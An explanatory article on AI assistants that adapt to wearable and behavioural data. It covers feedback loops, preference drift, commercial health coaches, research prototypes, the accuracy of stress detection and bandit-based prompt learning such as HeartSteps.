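# AI assistants that adapt to a user's body and behaviour: feedback loops, changing preferences and the user's ability to object

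## What is the feedback loop, and which assistants have one?

An adaptive personal assistant is software that measures its user, uses those measurements to choose what to show or suggest, and chooses again when new measurements arrive. Some measurements are physiological signals, such as heart rate, skin conductance, pupil size and movement during sleep. Others come from behavioural logs, which are records of what the user did, such as taps, purchases, messages, locations or workouts. Watches, rings and phones collect both kinds of data day and night. Companies now connect these devices to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which can turn a week of readings into a paragraph of advice.

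An assistant that adapts to a user's body and behaviour forms a feedback loop with the user if its action changes the user and the measured change alters its next action. Much of these products' usefulness comes from this loop, since a training plan that ignores a bad night's sleep is a poor one. The loop also worries researchers, because the assistant's past suggestions partly shape the wishes it later serves. Direct evidence is limited because few studies combine a conversational assistant with live bodily readings. Much of the relevant work concerns simpler devices, assistants without sensors, or mathematical models.

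### One evening, step by step

Ruth is an invented user. She is 41, sleeps badly, wears a watch day and night, and sings in a choir on Tuesdays.

The cycle starts with measurement. At 18:40 one Tuesday, her watch records a heart rate nine beats a minute above her usual for that hour, after a night of five hours and twenty minutes' sleep. Her phone's log shows that she skipped her lunchtime walk and answered work messages until half past six.

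The assistant uses these readings to make a state inference, an estimate of a condition such as stress, fatigue or interest. Here it infers that Ruth is probably tired and tense. It could be wrong, because climbing the stairs or looking forward to singing can also raise a person's heart rate.

The assistant then chooses an action, which can include doing nothing. Its policy is the rule for choosing an action based on the information it has. Ruth's assistant can stay silent, offer a breathing exercise or propose an early night. Following its policy, it sends her a message saying that her readings suggest a tiring day and that a quiet evening might do her good. Ruth stays at home. Her heart rate drops over the next hour, she sleeps for seven hours, and in the morning she taps the thumbs-up under the message.

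The remaining step, the update, can take two forms. In the simpler form, the policy stays the same but runs on new readings, so a better-rested Ruth gets a different suggestion on Wednesday. In the other, the policy itself changes. The system records that the "quiet evening" message worked on Ruth and becomes more likely to send it the following Tuesday. Both forms complete a feedback loop, but the system learns from Ruth's response only if its policy changes. This learning needs a reward, the number that the designers have set the system to increase, such as suggestions accepted or hours slept. Personalisation is a broader idea than either form of update, and means changing an assistant's behaviour according to information about one user. A coach that takes Ruth's bad knee into account is personalised even if nothing she does ever changes its advice again.

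This cycle has two weaknesses. First, Ruth's heart rate would probably have dropped anyway because she was resting on a sofa, and a system that attributes the drop to its message learns something false. Second, the watch doesn't record that she missed choir practice.

### Loops that settle and loops that run away

Engineers speak of negative feedback when the response to a deviation shrinks it, and of positive feedback when the response adds to it. The words carry no praise or blame. A line of arithmetic shows how they differ. Let *d* stand for the distance between Ruth's arousal and her resting level. Suppose that a fraction *r* of that distance would persist from one step to the next if nobody intervened, and that the assistant's reaction contributes a further *g* for each unit of distance:

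$$d_{t+1} = (r + g)\,d_t$$

In this example, *r* = 0.8. Without an assistant (*g* = 0), about 11% of the original tension is left after ten steps. With *g* = −0.3, the tension halves at every step. With *g* = +0.3, it grows by a tenth at every step and reaches 2.6 times its starting value after ten, which is a spiral. With *g* = +0.1, the tension still fades, but about 35% of it remains after ten steps. Nobody sees a spiral in this case, but the assistant is still amplifying the tension, and Ruth stays tense for longer. Correction can also be too strong. If *g* falls below −1.8, each response overshoots by more than the last. No human body is this linear, so the formula illustrates the two kinds of feedback but can't be used to predict how a real Ruth would respond.

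Yu, Wu and colleagues built a calming loop into a breathing guide that uses a phone and a ring with pulse and motion sensors. They describe it in *Enabling Adaptive Cardio-Respiratory Biofeedback Training on Ubiquitous Hand-Worn Devices*, a paper for a 2026 conference on human–computer interaction. The user rests the hand wearing the ring on the abdomen and breathes in time with a lotus leaf that opens and closes on the phone. Every five seconds, the software recalculates the user's breathing rate and heart-rate variability over the last 30 seconds. Heart-rate variability is the variation in the time between heartbeats, and it tends to rise as a person calms down.

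The policy changes the guide's pace only after the user's breathing has stayed within one breath a minute of the guide for three windows in a row. It then slows the guide if heart-rate variability has risen clearly above its average over the previous two minutes, and speeds it up if variability has fallen clearly below that average. The pace changes at most once every 30 seconds, to prevent the overshooting described above. The session starts at one breath every 4.5 seconds, or about 13 a minute.

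The user's body, rather than the code, determines the guide's target pace. Heart-rate variability peaks at a slow breathing pace that differs between people, usually between 4.5 and 6.5 breaths a minute. As the user calms down, the guide slows towards that pace. Slowing past it lowers variability, so the guide speeds up again. In a narrow range of conditions, the same rule can produce positive feedback, even in a device that calms most people most of the time. If variability drops while the user is still breathing quickly, the guide speeds up, away from the peak, and the faster breathing could lower variability again.

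On average that did not happen. Yu and colleagues stressed 48 people with a standard laboratory task and then gave each of them one five-minute breathing session, with 12 people using each version of the system. Heart-rate variability rose by 30.2 milliseconds in the adaptive group and by 3.4 in a group that followed a plain circle at a fixed pace. But the adaptive group also had the lotus and the hand posture, so the fairer comparison is with the group that had both of those and a fixed pace. The adaptive group kept at least rough time with the guide for 82% of the session, and this fixed-pace group did so for 79%. The study demonstrates a working loop on live bodily signals, but it doesn't establish how much of the calming came from the loop.

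An anecdote in *Personalizing Tech*, an undated web essay, illustrates the opposite case. A researcher in physiological computing recalls building a version of Tetris, around 2006, in which the player's skin conductance set the speed of the falling blocks. Skin conductance rises with sweating and so with emotional arousal. When the game got easier as the player grew anxious, nothing much happened, which is also a fair description of how a calming loop feels to the user. When it got harder instead, the player became more nervous, which made the game harder still, and it soon ended. The essay gives no measurements or number of players, but the comparison is useful because the sensor, the game and the player were the same in both versions, and the only difference was whether anxiety slowed the blocks or sped them up.

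The essay calls this arrangement a biocybernetic loop, a term that goes back to the 1990s. Alan Pope and colleagues at NASA's Langley Research Center recorded people's brain activity during a computer task that resembled flight-deck work, used it to calculate an index of their engagement, and switched part of the task between automatic and manual control according to the index. They ran the loop with both negative and positive feedback. An index that tracked engagement should behave differently under the two, so the size of the difference helped them choose between candidate indices. The NASA group was therefore using the loop partly to test the measurement, whereas the loop in a consumer product usually relies on an existing measurement.

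### Seconds, days and months

The breathing ring runs its whole cycle in about half a minute. A conversational assistant could complete a similar cycle within a single exchange if it read the user's pulse between replies and softened its wording when the pulse rose. Loops this fast are the easiest to study because one laboratory session contains many cycles and the experimenter can switch off the adaptation for half the participants.

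The feedback loop in coaching runs over days. Ruth's poor night changes Wednesday's suggestion, and what she does on Wednesday changes Thursday's. Many more outside factors affect the response here, including weather, work, illness and other people, so a single good night after a suggestion is weak evidence that the suggestion had any effect.

Over months, a person's habits can become fixed and their wants can change. Suppose that by spring Ruth has left the choir and no longer misses it. This is preference drift, a change over time in what a person wants or chooses, whatever its cause. Induced preference change is the part of the drift that would not have occurred without the assistant's actions. Ruth might have left the choir anyway, so identifying the induced part requires a comparison with similar people who had no assistant, or a different one. The comparison must also cover a long period,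 because each message to Ruth may have been sensible when it arrived, and the change may be visible only after many messages.

### What is on the market in late 2026

Google Health Coach covers more of the feedback loop than a chatbot that only answers questions about sleep. Google took it out of preview and began a worldwide release on 19 May 2026, as part of a $9.99-a-month subscription. According to the launch announcement, the coach draws on fitness and sleep metrics, nutrition and cycle tracking, location, local weather, and medical records, which users in the United States can sync. New users begin with a conversation about their goals, routine, equipment and injuries. *How we are building the personal health coach*, from Google Research, describes a software agent that handles the conversation and directs others, including one that retrieves and analyses data and one with expertise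 in fields such as fitness.

The coach also automatically saves details from conversations, such as past injuries or favourite exercises, as "Coach Notes" and uses them for insights, summaries and workout plans, according to a Google help page for the Fitbit app, the predecessor of Google Health. According to a separate Google help page, the coach also uses workout history, sleep data and earlier conversations to build a fitness plan.

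Bhatia (2026), in *I've used Google Health for 2 months. Here's what I love*, describes asking the coach once whether it was fine to take magnesium and another supplement together before bed. Almost every evening afterwards, the coach asked whether the routine was still going. A colleague at the same publication saw the same behaviour. Bhatia found no screen that showed what the coach had stored and essentially no way to make it forget, whereas Google's help page for the Fitbit app gives instructions for opening and erasing Coach Notes. The two accounts may describe different versions of the app. The episode changed Bhatia's behaviour as well as the coach's. Knowing how the coach would use a health question, Bhatia now hesitates to ask one and takes such questions to Gemini, Google's general chatbot, instead, so the coach's log of Bhatia's behaviour has started to change too.

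The coach sends messages unprompted. Google advertises "timely insights and nudges", and each day the coach suggests a focus based on the weather and the user's readiness and progress. Engadget's *Don't like Google Health's AI Coach?* explains that subscribers have been able to switch the coach off altogether since an update in August 2026, and can also hide its messages on the main screen or mute its notifications.

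As Google describes it, the coach completes a loop over days. A suggestion leads to a workout, the workout changes the readiness and progress figures, and these shape the next suggestion. This is the simpler form of update, in which a policy runs on fresh readings. Google also promises that the coach will adapt when a user tells it about a new goal, but the announcement does not describe a step in which the system checks how a person responded to earlier prompts and changes its policy accordingly. Reviews weakly suggest that there is no such step. Engadget's writer complains of daily advice to do a strength session and a light walk that were already part of the routine, and warns that users may end up ignoring the insights more often than they read them. A policy that learned from ignored messages should have stopped repeating this advice. However, two reviewers' experiences are not enough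 to settle the question, and a system that did learn from responses might still keep asking about magnesium if it counted any reply as success.

Google's competitors sell similar assistants, and Bhatia says that most trackers now have some form of built-in AI. In January 2026, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Health, a separate area of ChatGPT with its own memory, where users can connect medical records and Apple Health data. At launch, people used it by asking it questions. Since 2023, Whoop has offered a chat coach that bases its answers on readings from the company's wristband, and Oura's Advisor does something similar with readings from the company's ring. Samsung's watches use sleep and exercise data to give advice on bedtimes and running. Apple's Health app, among other things, stores readings that other companies' assistants use.

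The words "adaptive" and "personalised" can describe either a policy that changes or a fixed policy applied to new data, so marketing language can't establish which of these assistants learn from their users. Better evidence would be a published update rule, or a test in which some users follow a suggestion, others ignore it, and the two groups later receive advice that differs in ways their readings don't explain. Without either, the cautious view is that these assistants use personal data but have not been shown to learn from one person's responses.

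An assistant that reads data only when asked is further from having a full feedback loop than one that sends nudges. If Ruth asks how she slept, the answer may influence her, and next week's readings may show the influence. But this cycle runs only when she asks, and she knows each time that she has started it. An assistant that sends unprompted messages also chooses when the cycle runs.

### Two research prototypes

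*Emotion-Aware Digital Twin for a Large Language Model-Based Personalized Therapy Solution* (Al Ghoul, 2026) describes UbiMyTherapist, a University of Ottawa project in which a smartwatch records the user's pulse, a trained model estimates their emotional state from it, and a database stores the estimates with their times. When the user writes a message, the software sends it to the language model GPT-4o with a summary of recent emotional states, the user's medical history, and passages from a textbook of cognitive behavioural therapy. Al Ghoul calls the continuously updated profile a digital twin. The full design has a reactive mode, which answers messages, and a proactive mode, which detects distress from the signals and offers help unasked, for instance a spoken breathing exercise while the user is driving.

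The version that people tested was much smaller, with only the reactive mode and a text interface. Twenty-four participants each played one of three fictional characters: a student before exams, a person grieving for a friend, or someone with borderline personality disorder. Since a role-player's pulse wouldn't reflect the character's emotions, Al Ghoul wrote simulated emotional records covering the previous 30 days and loaded those instead. The conversations used no live bodily signals, so no sensor data on a participant's response shaped a later suggestion. Press coverage blurred the difference. The Next Web promised detection of distress "before you ask for help" in the headline of *Researchers built an AI therapist that reads your smartwatch and earbuds*, although it mentioned in the article that the evaluation covered the reactive mode.

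Each participant talked to four systems and rated them from 1 to 5. For personalisation, plain GPT-4o scored 1.75 on average, GPT-4o with instructions to act as a therapist 3.38, the version with both those instructions and the textbook 4.00, and the full system 4.58. The full system added the medical history and the emotional records together, so the effect of the emotional records can't be separated from these ratings. The order of the conversations probably also favoured the full system. Al Ghoul used three orders, all with plain GPT-4o third, and 16 of the 24 participants talked to the full system immediately after it, when most systems would have seemed attentive by comparison. Five mental health professionals who read a sample of transcripts also rated the full system highest, but only narrowly, at 4.02 against 3.82 for the version with therapist instructions alone.

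The other prototype is cruder, but it takes measurements from a live person. Gellisch and Burr (2025), in *Establishing a real-time biomarker-to-LLM interface*, connected a chest strap to a GPT-4 model. A small computer receives the intervals between successive heartbeats, discards implausible values, and calculates measures of heart-rate variability over the last 60 seconds. It sends these measures to a web server, which provides new values every five seconds. The language model fetches them only when a prompt instructs it to.

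In one demonstration, the model asked a participant an easy general-knowledge question and then a hard one, and fetched the readings after each answer. Heart rate rose from 58 to 66 beats a minute, and the measure of heart-rate variability most closely tied to calm fell by half, from 52 to 26 milliseconds. The ratio of slow to fast variations moved in the opposite direction to the one usually associated with stress, but physiologists dispute what that ratio means. Gellisch and Burr present the exercise as an illustration, not a validated test of stress. The prompt had fixed both questions in advance, so the reading after the easy one could not affect the hard one, and the feedback loop was incomplete. Gellisch and Burr report that in other trials the model completed the loop by commenting on signs of stress and adjusting its tone, but they did not measure whether the change in tone affected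 the wearer.

The connection was also unreliable. During about two hours of final testing, the researchers had to repeat a prompt six times to restore it, and the model once returned made-up heart data. They fixed the fault by adjusting the pipeline. When the numbers are only displayed, such an error is a nuisance that an attentive user might catch, but in a complete loop the assistant would use the made-up data to choose its next message.

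## How much do wearable data and logs reveal about a person?

Wearable sensors measure only light, electricity and movement. Software has to estimate tiredness, stress or sleep from these readings, which adds errors even when the readings reach an assistant intact.

### From reflected light to a stress score

A watch measures the pulse by shining light into the skin and recording how much is reflected. *The Use of Digitally Assessed Stress Levels to Model Change Processes* explains that arteries absorb light better than surrounding tissue, so the reflection rises and falls with each heartbeat. The timing of the beats gives the heart rate and heart-rate variability. A chest strap records the heart's electrical activity instead and measures variability more accurately. At rest and during sleep, heart rate measured at the wrist agrees reasonably well with an electrical recording, according to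 *Identifying Burnout in Pediatric Clinicians Using Wearable Biometric Data*.

Researchers often use the stress score from Garmin sports watches. Every three minutes, a proprietary algorithm uses heart-rate variability to estimate the balance between the nerves that rouse the body and those that calm it, and scores it from 0 to 100. The watch gives no score during physical activity, because exertion would look like stress. *Factors Associated with Wearable-Derived Physiological Stress Indicators Among Clinical Nurses* points out that posture and time of day may still affect the score.

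A skin-conductance sensor measures how easily the skin conducts a small electric current, and software often reduces the result to the number of peaks per minute. An accelerometer records movement, which the watch uses to count steps and infer when the wearer is asleep. Sleep laboratories define the stages of sleep mainly by brain activity, which a watch doesn't record, so it estimates them from movement and pulse. *Identifying Burnout in Pediatric Clinicians* therefore treats wearable sleep data as suitable for tracking patterns over time but not for precise staging. Ruth's watch can show fairly well that she sleeps less in November than in June, but its figure for last night's deep sleep is less reliable.

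### One reading, many states

Coffee, fear, the stairs, the memory of a difficult meeting or the thought of choir can all raise Ruth's pulse. Researchers can rule out some of these causes in advance. *Integrating Physiological Data with Large Language Models for Empathic Human-AI Interaction* (Dongre, Behravan and colleagues, 2024) describes a chatbot that received a stress estimate from a smartwatch and was tried with eight doctoral students. The researchers asked the students to avoid coffee, tobacco and hard exercise for the day, which few people who buy a watch do in everyday life.

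Pleasant excitement is harder to rule out as the cause of a high stress score. *Examining the Use of Consumer Wearable Devices and Digital Tools*, a review of stress measurement in students, summarises a study in which the Garmin stress score was associated with positive moods of moderate and high intensity but not with agitated negative moods. An assistant that sent a breathing exercise whenever this score rose could easily interrupt someone who was enjoying themselves. In another study from the same review, heart rate tracked self-reported stress better than the stress score did.

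Some assistants treat a single measure as a direct indicator of stress. *AdaptAI* (Gadhvi, Petkar and colleagues, 2025) describes an office assistant that calculates the percentage of successive heartbeat intervals that differ by more than 50 milliseconds. Below 20%, it classifies the user as highly stressed and adopts a motivating tone. Above 50%, it classifies them as relaxed and answers neutrally. Healthy people differ widely on this measure, which also tends to fall with age, so a fixed cut-off could label older users as stressed even when they are calm.

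### Accuracy in the laboratory and in daily life

In a typical laboratory study, experimenters put people through a stressful task and a restful one, and train a model to tell the recordings apart. The fairest test uses people whose data the model has never seen. *Stress Detection from Multimodal Wearable Sensor Data* (2025) did this with 21 people and reached about 88% accuracy with all the sensors. Physiological signals alone gave between 79% and 84% for five of the six kinds of model, and much less for the sixth. Movement alone matched the full set of sensors in all six. If people move differently during the stressful task, a model can score well by recognising the task, which is little help in detecting stress on a train or at a desk.

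Accuracy also varies widely between people, which the averages don't show. For 3 of those 21, accuracy was below 64% when the model chose among three states. *Retrieval-Augmented Personalization with Foundation Models for Wearable Stress Detection* (2026) reports an average of 88% across 15 people, with individual results from 70% to almost 100%. *Volatile Organic Compounds for Stress Detection* (2025), which tested low-cost sensors on 24 people, reports 65.3% accuracy on people the model had not seen. That was 12 points lower than when the same person's data could appear in both the training and test sets. Accuracy was 93.5% for one participant and 38.9%, worse than a coin toss, for another. Heart measures alone reached 69.1% in that study, and skin conductance alone reached 57.6%.

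Results are much weaker in daily life, at least for stress. In *Associations Between Ecological Momentary Assessment and Passive Sensor Data*, Siepe, Tutunji and colleagues (2025) studied 781 students in the Netherlands who wore a Garmin watch and answered four short surveys a day for about three months. The association between reported stress and the watch's stress score was 0.026, on a scale where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. When a student's reported stress rose by one point out of seven, the watch's score rose by about half a point out of 100, while evening scores were almost 23 points higher than morning ones. For a substantial number of students, the watch's score was estimated to fall as reported stress rose.

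The other measures matched people's own reports more closely. Reported tiredness had an association of −0.082 with Garmin's "body battery", an estimate of remaining energy. The association between reported sleep quality and measured sleep duration was 0.26, and people slept about 20 minutes longer on nights they rated one point better. The stress result barely changed when the researchers tried 15 ways of matching the readings to the surveys.

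Self-reports are also an imperfect standard. "Stress" can mean physical strain or a judgement about how one's day is going, and the watch may measure the first while the survey measures the second. The students reported little stress, averaging 2.4 out of 7, so there were few strong episodes to detect. But an assistant that tells Ruth she seems stressed is making a claim about how she feels, and the watch's scores were almost unrelated to how the students said they felt.

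Stress detectors are less accurate outside the laboratory partly because the signal is worse. Straps slip, arms move, and people take the watch off to charge it. For the typical student in the Dutch study, the stress score was missing at about four in ten survey times. The labels are also worse, because an experimenter knows when a stressful task began and ended, whereas people in daily life usually mark isolated moments, as *Evaluation of Stress Detection as Time Series Events* (2025) observes. If Ruth has a tense half-hour and doesn't record it, that time is labelled calm, and a detector that correctly detects her stress is scored as wrong.

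A model fitted to one person avoids some of these problems because it can compare Ruth's pulse with her own normal level instead of other people's. It can also learn that her readings move in an unusual direction, which a general model would average away. *Before You Scroll Again* (Ahmed, Enkmann et al., 2026) cites a study of 678 people in which partly personalised models inferred mood substantially better than general ones. However, Ruth has to answer questions about her mood for a while, and she may have to do so again later because people's patterns shift.

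### Most alarms can be false

A stress detector with good laboratory results can still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose Ruth is stressed in 10% of her waking hours. Her detector raises an alarm in 85% of her stressed hours (its sensitivity) and stays silent in 85% of her calm ones (its specificity).

In 1,000 waking hours, or about nine weeks, Ruth has 100 stressed hours and 900 calm ones. The detector correctly flags 85 of the stressed hours and wrongly flags 135 of the calm ones. Of its 220 alarms, 61% are false. With *p* for the share of hours that are stressful, the calculation is:

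$$\text{false share} = \frac{(1-\text{specificity})(1-p)}{(1-\text{specificity})(1-p)+\text{sensitivity}\times p} = \frac{0.15\times 0.9}{0.15\times 0.9+0.85\times 0.1}\approx 0.61$$

Ruth would get between three and four alarms a day, about two of them false. If sensitivity and specificity were both 65%, close to the accuracy in the low-cost sensor study for people the model had not been trained on, 83% of the alarms would be false. To cut the false share to 10% without missing more stressed hours, the detector would need a specificity of about 99%. Accuracy alone is misleading here, because a detector that never raised an alarm would be right in 90% of Ruth's hours, more often than this one.

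### When a language model interprets the readings

In a January 2026 Washington Post column, Geoffrey Fowler reported that ChatGPT rated his health differently when he repeated the same request. The Philadelphia Inquirer reprinted the column as *I let ChatGPT analyze a decade of my Apple Watch data* (2026). Fowler connected ChatGPT Health to records of 29 million steps and 6 million heartbeat measurements, and asked for a simple score for heart health and longevity. It gave him an F. After he added his medical records, the grade for his cardiovascular health over the decade rose to a D. When he repeated the question, the grade varied between F and B. Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, gave him grades between C and B−.

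Fowler's doctor disagreed with the F grade and considered his risk of a heart attack very low. Eric Topol, a cardiologist who reviewed the analysis, called it baseless. ChatGPT had relied heavily on the watch's estimate of the most oxygen his body can use during exercise, although independent researchers have found that such estimates are 13% too low on average. Fowler's resting heart rate readings also shifted whenever he bought a new watch, and ChatGPT treated those shifts as changes in his health. In some conversations, it lost track of his age and sex.

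This was one reporter's test of an early product, and there is no medical standard for a letter grade of longevity. OpenAI said that it could not reproduce such wide swings, but that ChatGPT might weigh data sources slightly differently from one conversation to the next. Still, the stored readings stayed the same while the interpretation changed, so a user who asked only once would not have known that asking again might produce a B.

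Language models also tend to supply causes that the data don't support. *Causal Stories from Sensor Traces* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested three small models by asking them to explain unusual days in students' lives, such as one with very little sleep. The models worked from behavioural logs and self-reports, and no user acted on their answers. Another language model checked 14,922 explanations for 16 kinds of overreach. When the prompt set few limits, explanations contained a little over two of these kinds on average. The models usually described the unusual day correctly but then attributed it to stress, fatigue or social withdrawal without enough evidence.

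Instructing the models to stay within the evidence lowered the overreach score by about 40%. Giving them more data lowered the average score in two of the three datasets. But without the instruction, GPT-5-nano's score was slightly higher with the fullest records than with the sparsest in all three. The exact rates are uncertain, because two human reviewers agreed only 75% of the time on whether an explanation contained any overreach. Larger models may do better than those Zhu and colleagues tested.

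On *WearableQA* (2026), a set of test questions about real users' long-term records, models also generally fell short when they had to calculate answers directly from raw measurements. Developers can use ordinary software for the arithmetic, and *Toward Personalized Sleep Guidance from Wearable Data Using Language Models* (2026) lists several systems that add statistical analysis or outside tools to a language model. But even a correct average of Ruth's sleep wouldn't explain why she slept badly.

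### Predicting regret from a phone and a watch

Ahmed and colleagues compared how well bodily signals and behavioural logs predict whether a person is about to start a social media session they will regret, which an assistant might well need to know. They collected data for a week, without sending prompts to discourage anyone, and afterwards tested whether a model could have predicted these sessions.

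The 21 participants were mostly undergraduates, aged 18 to 33. An app on each participant's phone logged when other apps opened and closed, and asked for a regret rating from 1 to 7 after social media sessions. An $80 smartwatch recorded heart rate, skin temperature and movement for one minute in every five. The study collected 1,445 rated sessions. About a third counted as regretted, meaning that the rating was above that participant's own median.

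The model used only data available before a session began, which were 16 measures from the phone, such as screen time and the hour of day, and 19 from the watch. Ahmed and colleagues scored the model by the probability that it would rank a randomly chosen regretted session above a randomly chosen session that was not regretted. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For known users, they trained the model on 70% of each person's sessions and tested it on the remaining 30%. For new users, they trained it on everyone else's sessions.

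| Data used | Known user | New user |
|---|---|---|
| Phone log | 0.732 | 0.536 |
| Watch | 0.701 | 0.565 |
| Both | 0.740 | 0.555 |

Adding the watch to the phone log raised the score for known users by 0.008, less than the score typically varied between random divisions of the sessions. The comparison is also slightly uneven, because only 19 participants had usable watch data. Among those 19, five reached 0.70, a common threshold for acceptable prediction, with the phone log alone, and five did so with both sources. Four people were in both groups. For new users, all three versions were close to chance.

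The watch's heart-rate and skin-temperature data contributed even less than these scores suggest, because none of it remained after the researchers removed uninformative measures. The combined model kept four measures: the current and previous days' screen time, the previous day's steps and the day of the week. Only the step count came from the watch, and most phones can count steps themselves. A better sensor might have contributed more, since this one was cheap and had no data before 24% of sessions.

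The scores for known users are probably higher than an assistant would achieve when predicting future days, because Ahmed and colleagues split each person's sessions at random instead of training on earlier days and testing on later ones. Three of the four surviving measures have the same value for every session on a given day, so a model could learn from some of Tuesday's sessions that Tuesday was a bad day and then score well on the rest of Tuesday's sessions.

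### A state is not a preference

After each session, participants reported whether they had spent more or less time than they intended. Spending more time than intended was the study's best indicator of regret, and neither device could measure it. It was about twice as strongly associated with regret as the session's actual length was. Participants also reported their regret in the same survey, so a bad mood could have affected both answers, but the result fits what they said in interviews. One had opened an app to look up something important and came across a feed of short videos: "I'm not here for this, but I ended up getting caught in it."

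A log alone would show that a person watched videos, and software might infer an interest in them. Pulse data might suggest that the videos were exciting. Neither shows that the person wanted to watch. A preference concerns what someone would choose among the options they have, sometimes on reflection, whereas excitement is a state. Arousal shows that something matters to Ruth, but not whether she wants it. Her pulse may rise before choir because she loves singing or because she dreads a solo, and she may want to sing the solo even if she dreads it. To find out what she wants, an assistant would need to ask her, or at least observe choices she made without its prompting.

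An assistant can change what Ruth does even when it misreads her. She often can't check its inference, because she may have no other record of why she slept badly, and "your readings suggest stress" sounds like a measurement even when it is a guess. If she then pays closer attention to her body, the message may cause some of the tension it reported. Psychologists have studied this possibility by giving people false readings of their own heartbeat.

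When Fowler got the F, he panicked and went for a run, and only then sent the report to his doctor. If an assistant were rewarded for minutes of exercise, the F would count as a success because it led to that run.

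## How does an assistant learn which prompts work on one person?

The fact that Fowler went for a run once after an alarming grade is weak evidence of what gets him to exercise. To learn that, an assistant would have to send him different messages on many occasions, record what he did after each one, and use the results to choose what to send next.

Health researchers call a prompt a just-in-time adaptive intervention if its timing and content depend on the user's measured state. Decision rules determine whether to send a prompt and what it should contain, based on the user's current context, such as time, place and stress level (Liao, Greenewald and colleagues, 2019, *Personalized HeartSteps*). Designers usually write these rules using behavioural theory, expert opinion and older data. But the theories are seldom precise enough to determine which prompt will help at which moment, so some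 designers use software that learns this from the user's responses.

The software can learn in two ways. A statistical algorithm can keep a running estimate of how well each prompt works and revise it after every response. Or a language model can read a growing record of what happened after earlier prompts, while its weights, the numbers set during training, stay the same.

### Two prompts and twenty evenings

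Suppose Ruth's assistant has two prompts for the early evening. Prompt A reads "It's dry out. Ten minutes round the block?" and prompt B reads "Your evening plan is ready." The assistant sends each on ten evenings and counts a success if her watch records a walk within half an hour. A succeeds six times and B three times. These figures are invented.

Ten tries of each prompt are weak evidence for sending A every evening. If both prompts really worked 45% of the time, their results would still differ by three or more successes about one time in four. Dropping B now might mean losing the better prompt, but continuing to test both equally would waste many evenings on the worse one. Statisticians call this a bandit problem, after the gambler who must find out which of several slot machines ("one-armed bandits") pays best while spending money on all of them. In a contextual bandit, the best choice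 also depends on the circumstances, so A might do well on dry Saturdays and badly on choir Tuesdays.

Thompson sampling is a common way to handle the problem. The assistant starts with a uniform prior, which means that it treats every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally plausible for each prompt. After *s* successes and *f* failures, the plausible rates follow a beta distribution whose mean is (*s* + 1)/(*s* + *f* + 2):

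$$A:\ \mathrm{Beta}(7,5),\ \text{mean } \tfrac{7}{12}\approx 0.58 \qquad B:\ \mathrm{Beta}(4,8),\ \text{mean } \tfrac{4}{12}\approx 0.33$$

To choose the next prompt, the assistant draws one random rate from each prompt's distribution and sends the prompt with the higher draw. Ruth gets A if it draws 0.52 for A and 0.37 for B, but B if it draws 0.44 for A and 0.49 for B. With these counts, the assistant has about a 10% chance of sending B next. If it does, B's mean rises to 5/13 (0.38) when Ruth goes for a walk or falls to 4/13 (0.31) when she stays in. The assistant experiments less as evidence builds up. After 100 tries of each prompt with the same proportions of successes, B would have the higher draw less than once in 10,000 times.

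Now suppose the designers define success as opening the app. Prompt A puts everything Ruth needs on the locked screen, so she opens the app after two of the ten. Prompt B leaves out the plan, so she opens it after eight.

| Success means | A succeeds | B succeeds | Posterior means (A, B) | Chance that the next prompt is A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Went for a walk | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0.58, 0.33 | about 90% |
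| Opened the app | 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 0.25, 0.75 | under 1% |

Ruth's behaviour and the algorithm are the same in both rows. Real designers also have to choose a reward. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026), a survey of statistical problems in this field, lists step counts, people's feelings about physical activity and engagement with the app as possible rewards for one walking app.

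The counts also include no evenings without a prompt. If Ruth would go for a walk on five evenings in ten anyway, A adds one walk and B prevents two. An algorithm that chooses only between A and B can't be used to detect this, because it has no data on what she does without a prompt.

### Testing prompts against silence

HeartSteps, the walking app in that survey, does compare sending a prompt with sending nothing. It is the best-documented real case of an app that learns from individual users, though its first version did no learning. *Efficacy of Contextually Tailored Suggestions for Physical Activity* (Klasnja, Smith and colleagues, 2018) reports a six-week trial of that version with 44 adults, though later papers count only 37 of them. At five times each day, chosen by the user, the app decided at random whether to send a suggestion suited to the user's situation. The chance of a walking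 suggestion was 30% each time, regardless of what had happened before.

This design is a micro-randomised trial, which randomises occasions within each person's day, whereas an ordinary trial randomises which people get the app. Each HeartSteps user had up to 210 of these occasions in six weeks. The researchers could then compare the steps people took in the half-hour after a prompt with the steps the same people took after an occasion without one.

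Over the whole trial, a walking suggestion raised the step count in the next half-hour by an average of 24%, or 59 steps, which implies that people took about 250 steps in a half-hour without one. The gain is less than a minute of walking, although a person who received one or two prompts every day for years might still benefit a little. Suggestions to break up sitting had no detectable effect on steps.

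The half-hour window can't show whether a prompt made Ruth walk more that day. If a prompt at six gets her to take the walk she had planned for seven, it counts as a success, even though she has walked no further by the end of the day. Oba, Moriishi and colleagues (2025), in *Mobile-Based Ecological Momentary Intervention for Improving Physical Activity in Adults*, consider the effectiveness of momentary prompts not sufficiently established, because the design of the prompts varies so much between studies.

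The effect also shrank over the six-week trial. At the start, a walking suggestion added 271 steps, more than doubling the count. In the same data, Liao and colleagues found that after a period with more prompts, the next prompt had a smaller effect and later step counts were lower. Chance largely determined who had received more prompts recently, so the most likely explanation is that people got used to the prompts or tired of them. A coach that sent Ruth more messages whenever one worked could therefore make them less effective.

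### An algorithm that learns from each user

The second version, HeartSteps V2, replaced the fixed 30% chance with a learning algorithm. Its users had blood pressure in the range of stage 1 hypertension, the mildest grade of high blood pressure. They wore a Fitbit tracker for a week, then received suggestions at random for another week, after which the algorithm decided whether to send each suggestion. It learned separately for each user from step counts, location, outdoor temperature and use of the app. It used no physiological signals such as heart rate and didn't converse with users.

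The algorithm's reward is the logarithm of the number of steps in the half-hour after each decision. The logarithm stops one long walk from outweighing many short ones, since going from 100 steps to 200 counts for as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000. Liao and colleagues model the reward *R* in a situation *S* as

$$R = \text{baseline}(S) + a\, f(S)^{\top}\beta + \text{noise}$$

where *a* is 1 if the app sends a suggestion and 0 if it stays silent. The vector *f*(*S*) holds a few facts about the moment, such as whether the user is at home or at work, and β holds the weight of each fact. The product of the two is the extra reward that the algorithm expects from sending a suggestion now. In Ruth's example, each prompt had a beta distribution over its success rate. HeartSteps has a normal distribution over the weights instead, and updates it every night. The starting distribution comes from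 the first trial, so a new user doesn't have to sit through weeks of guesswork.

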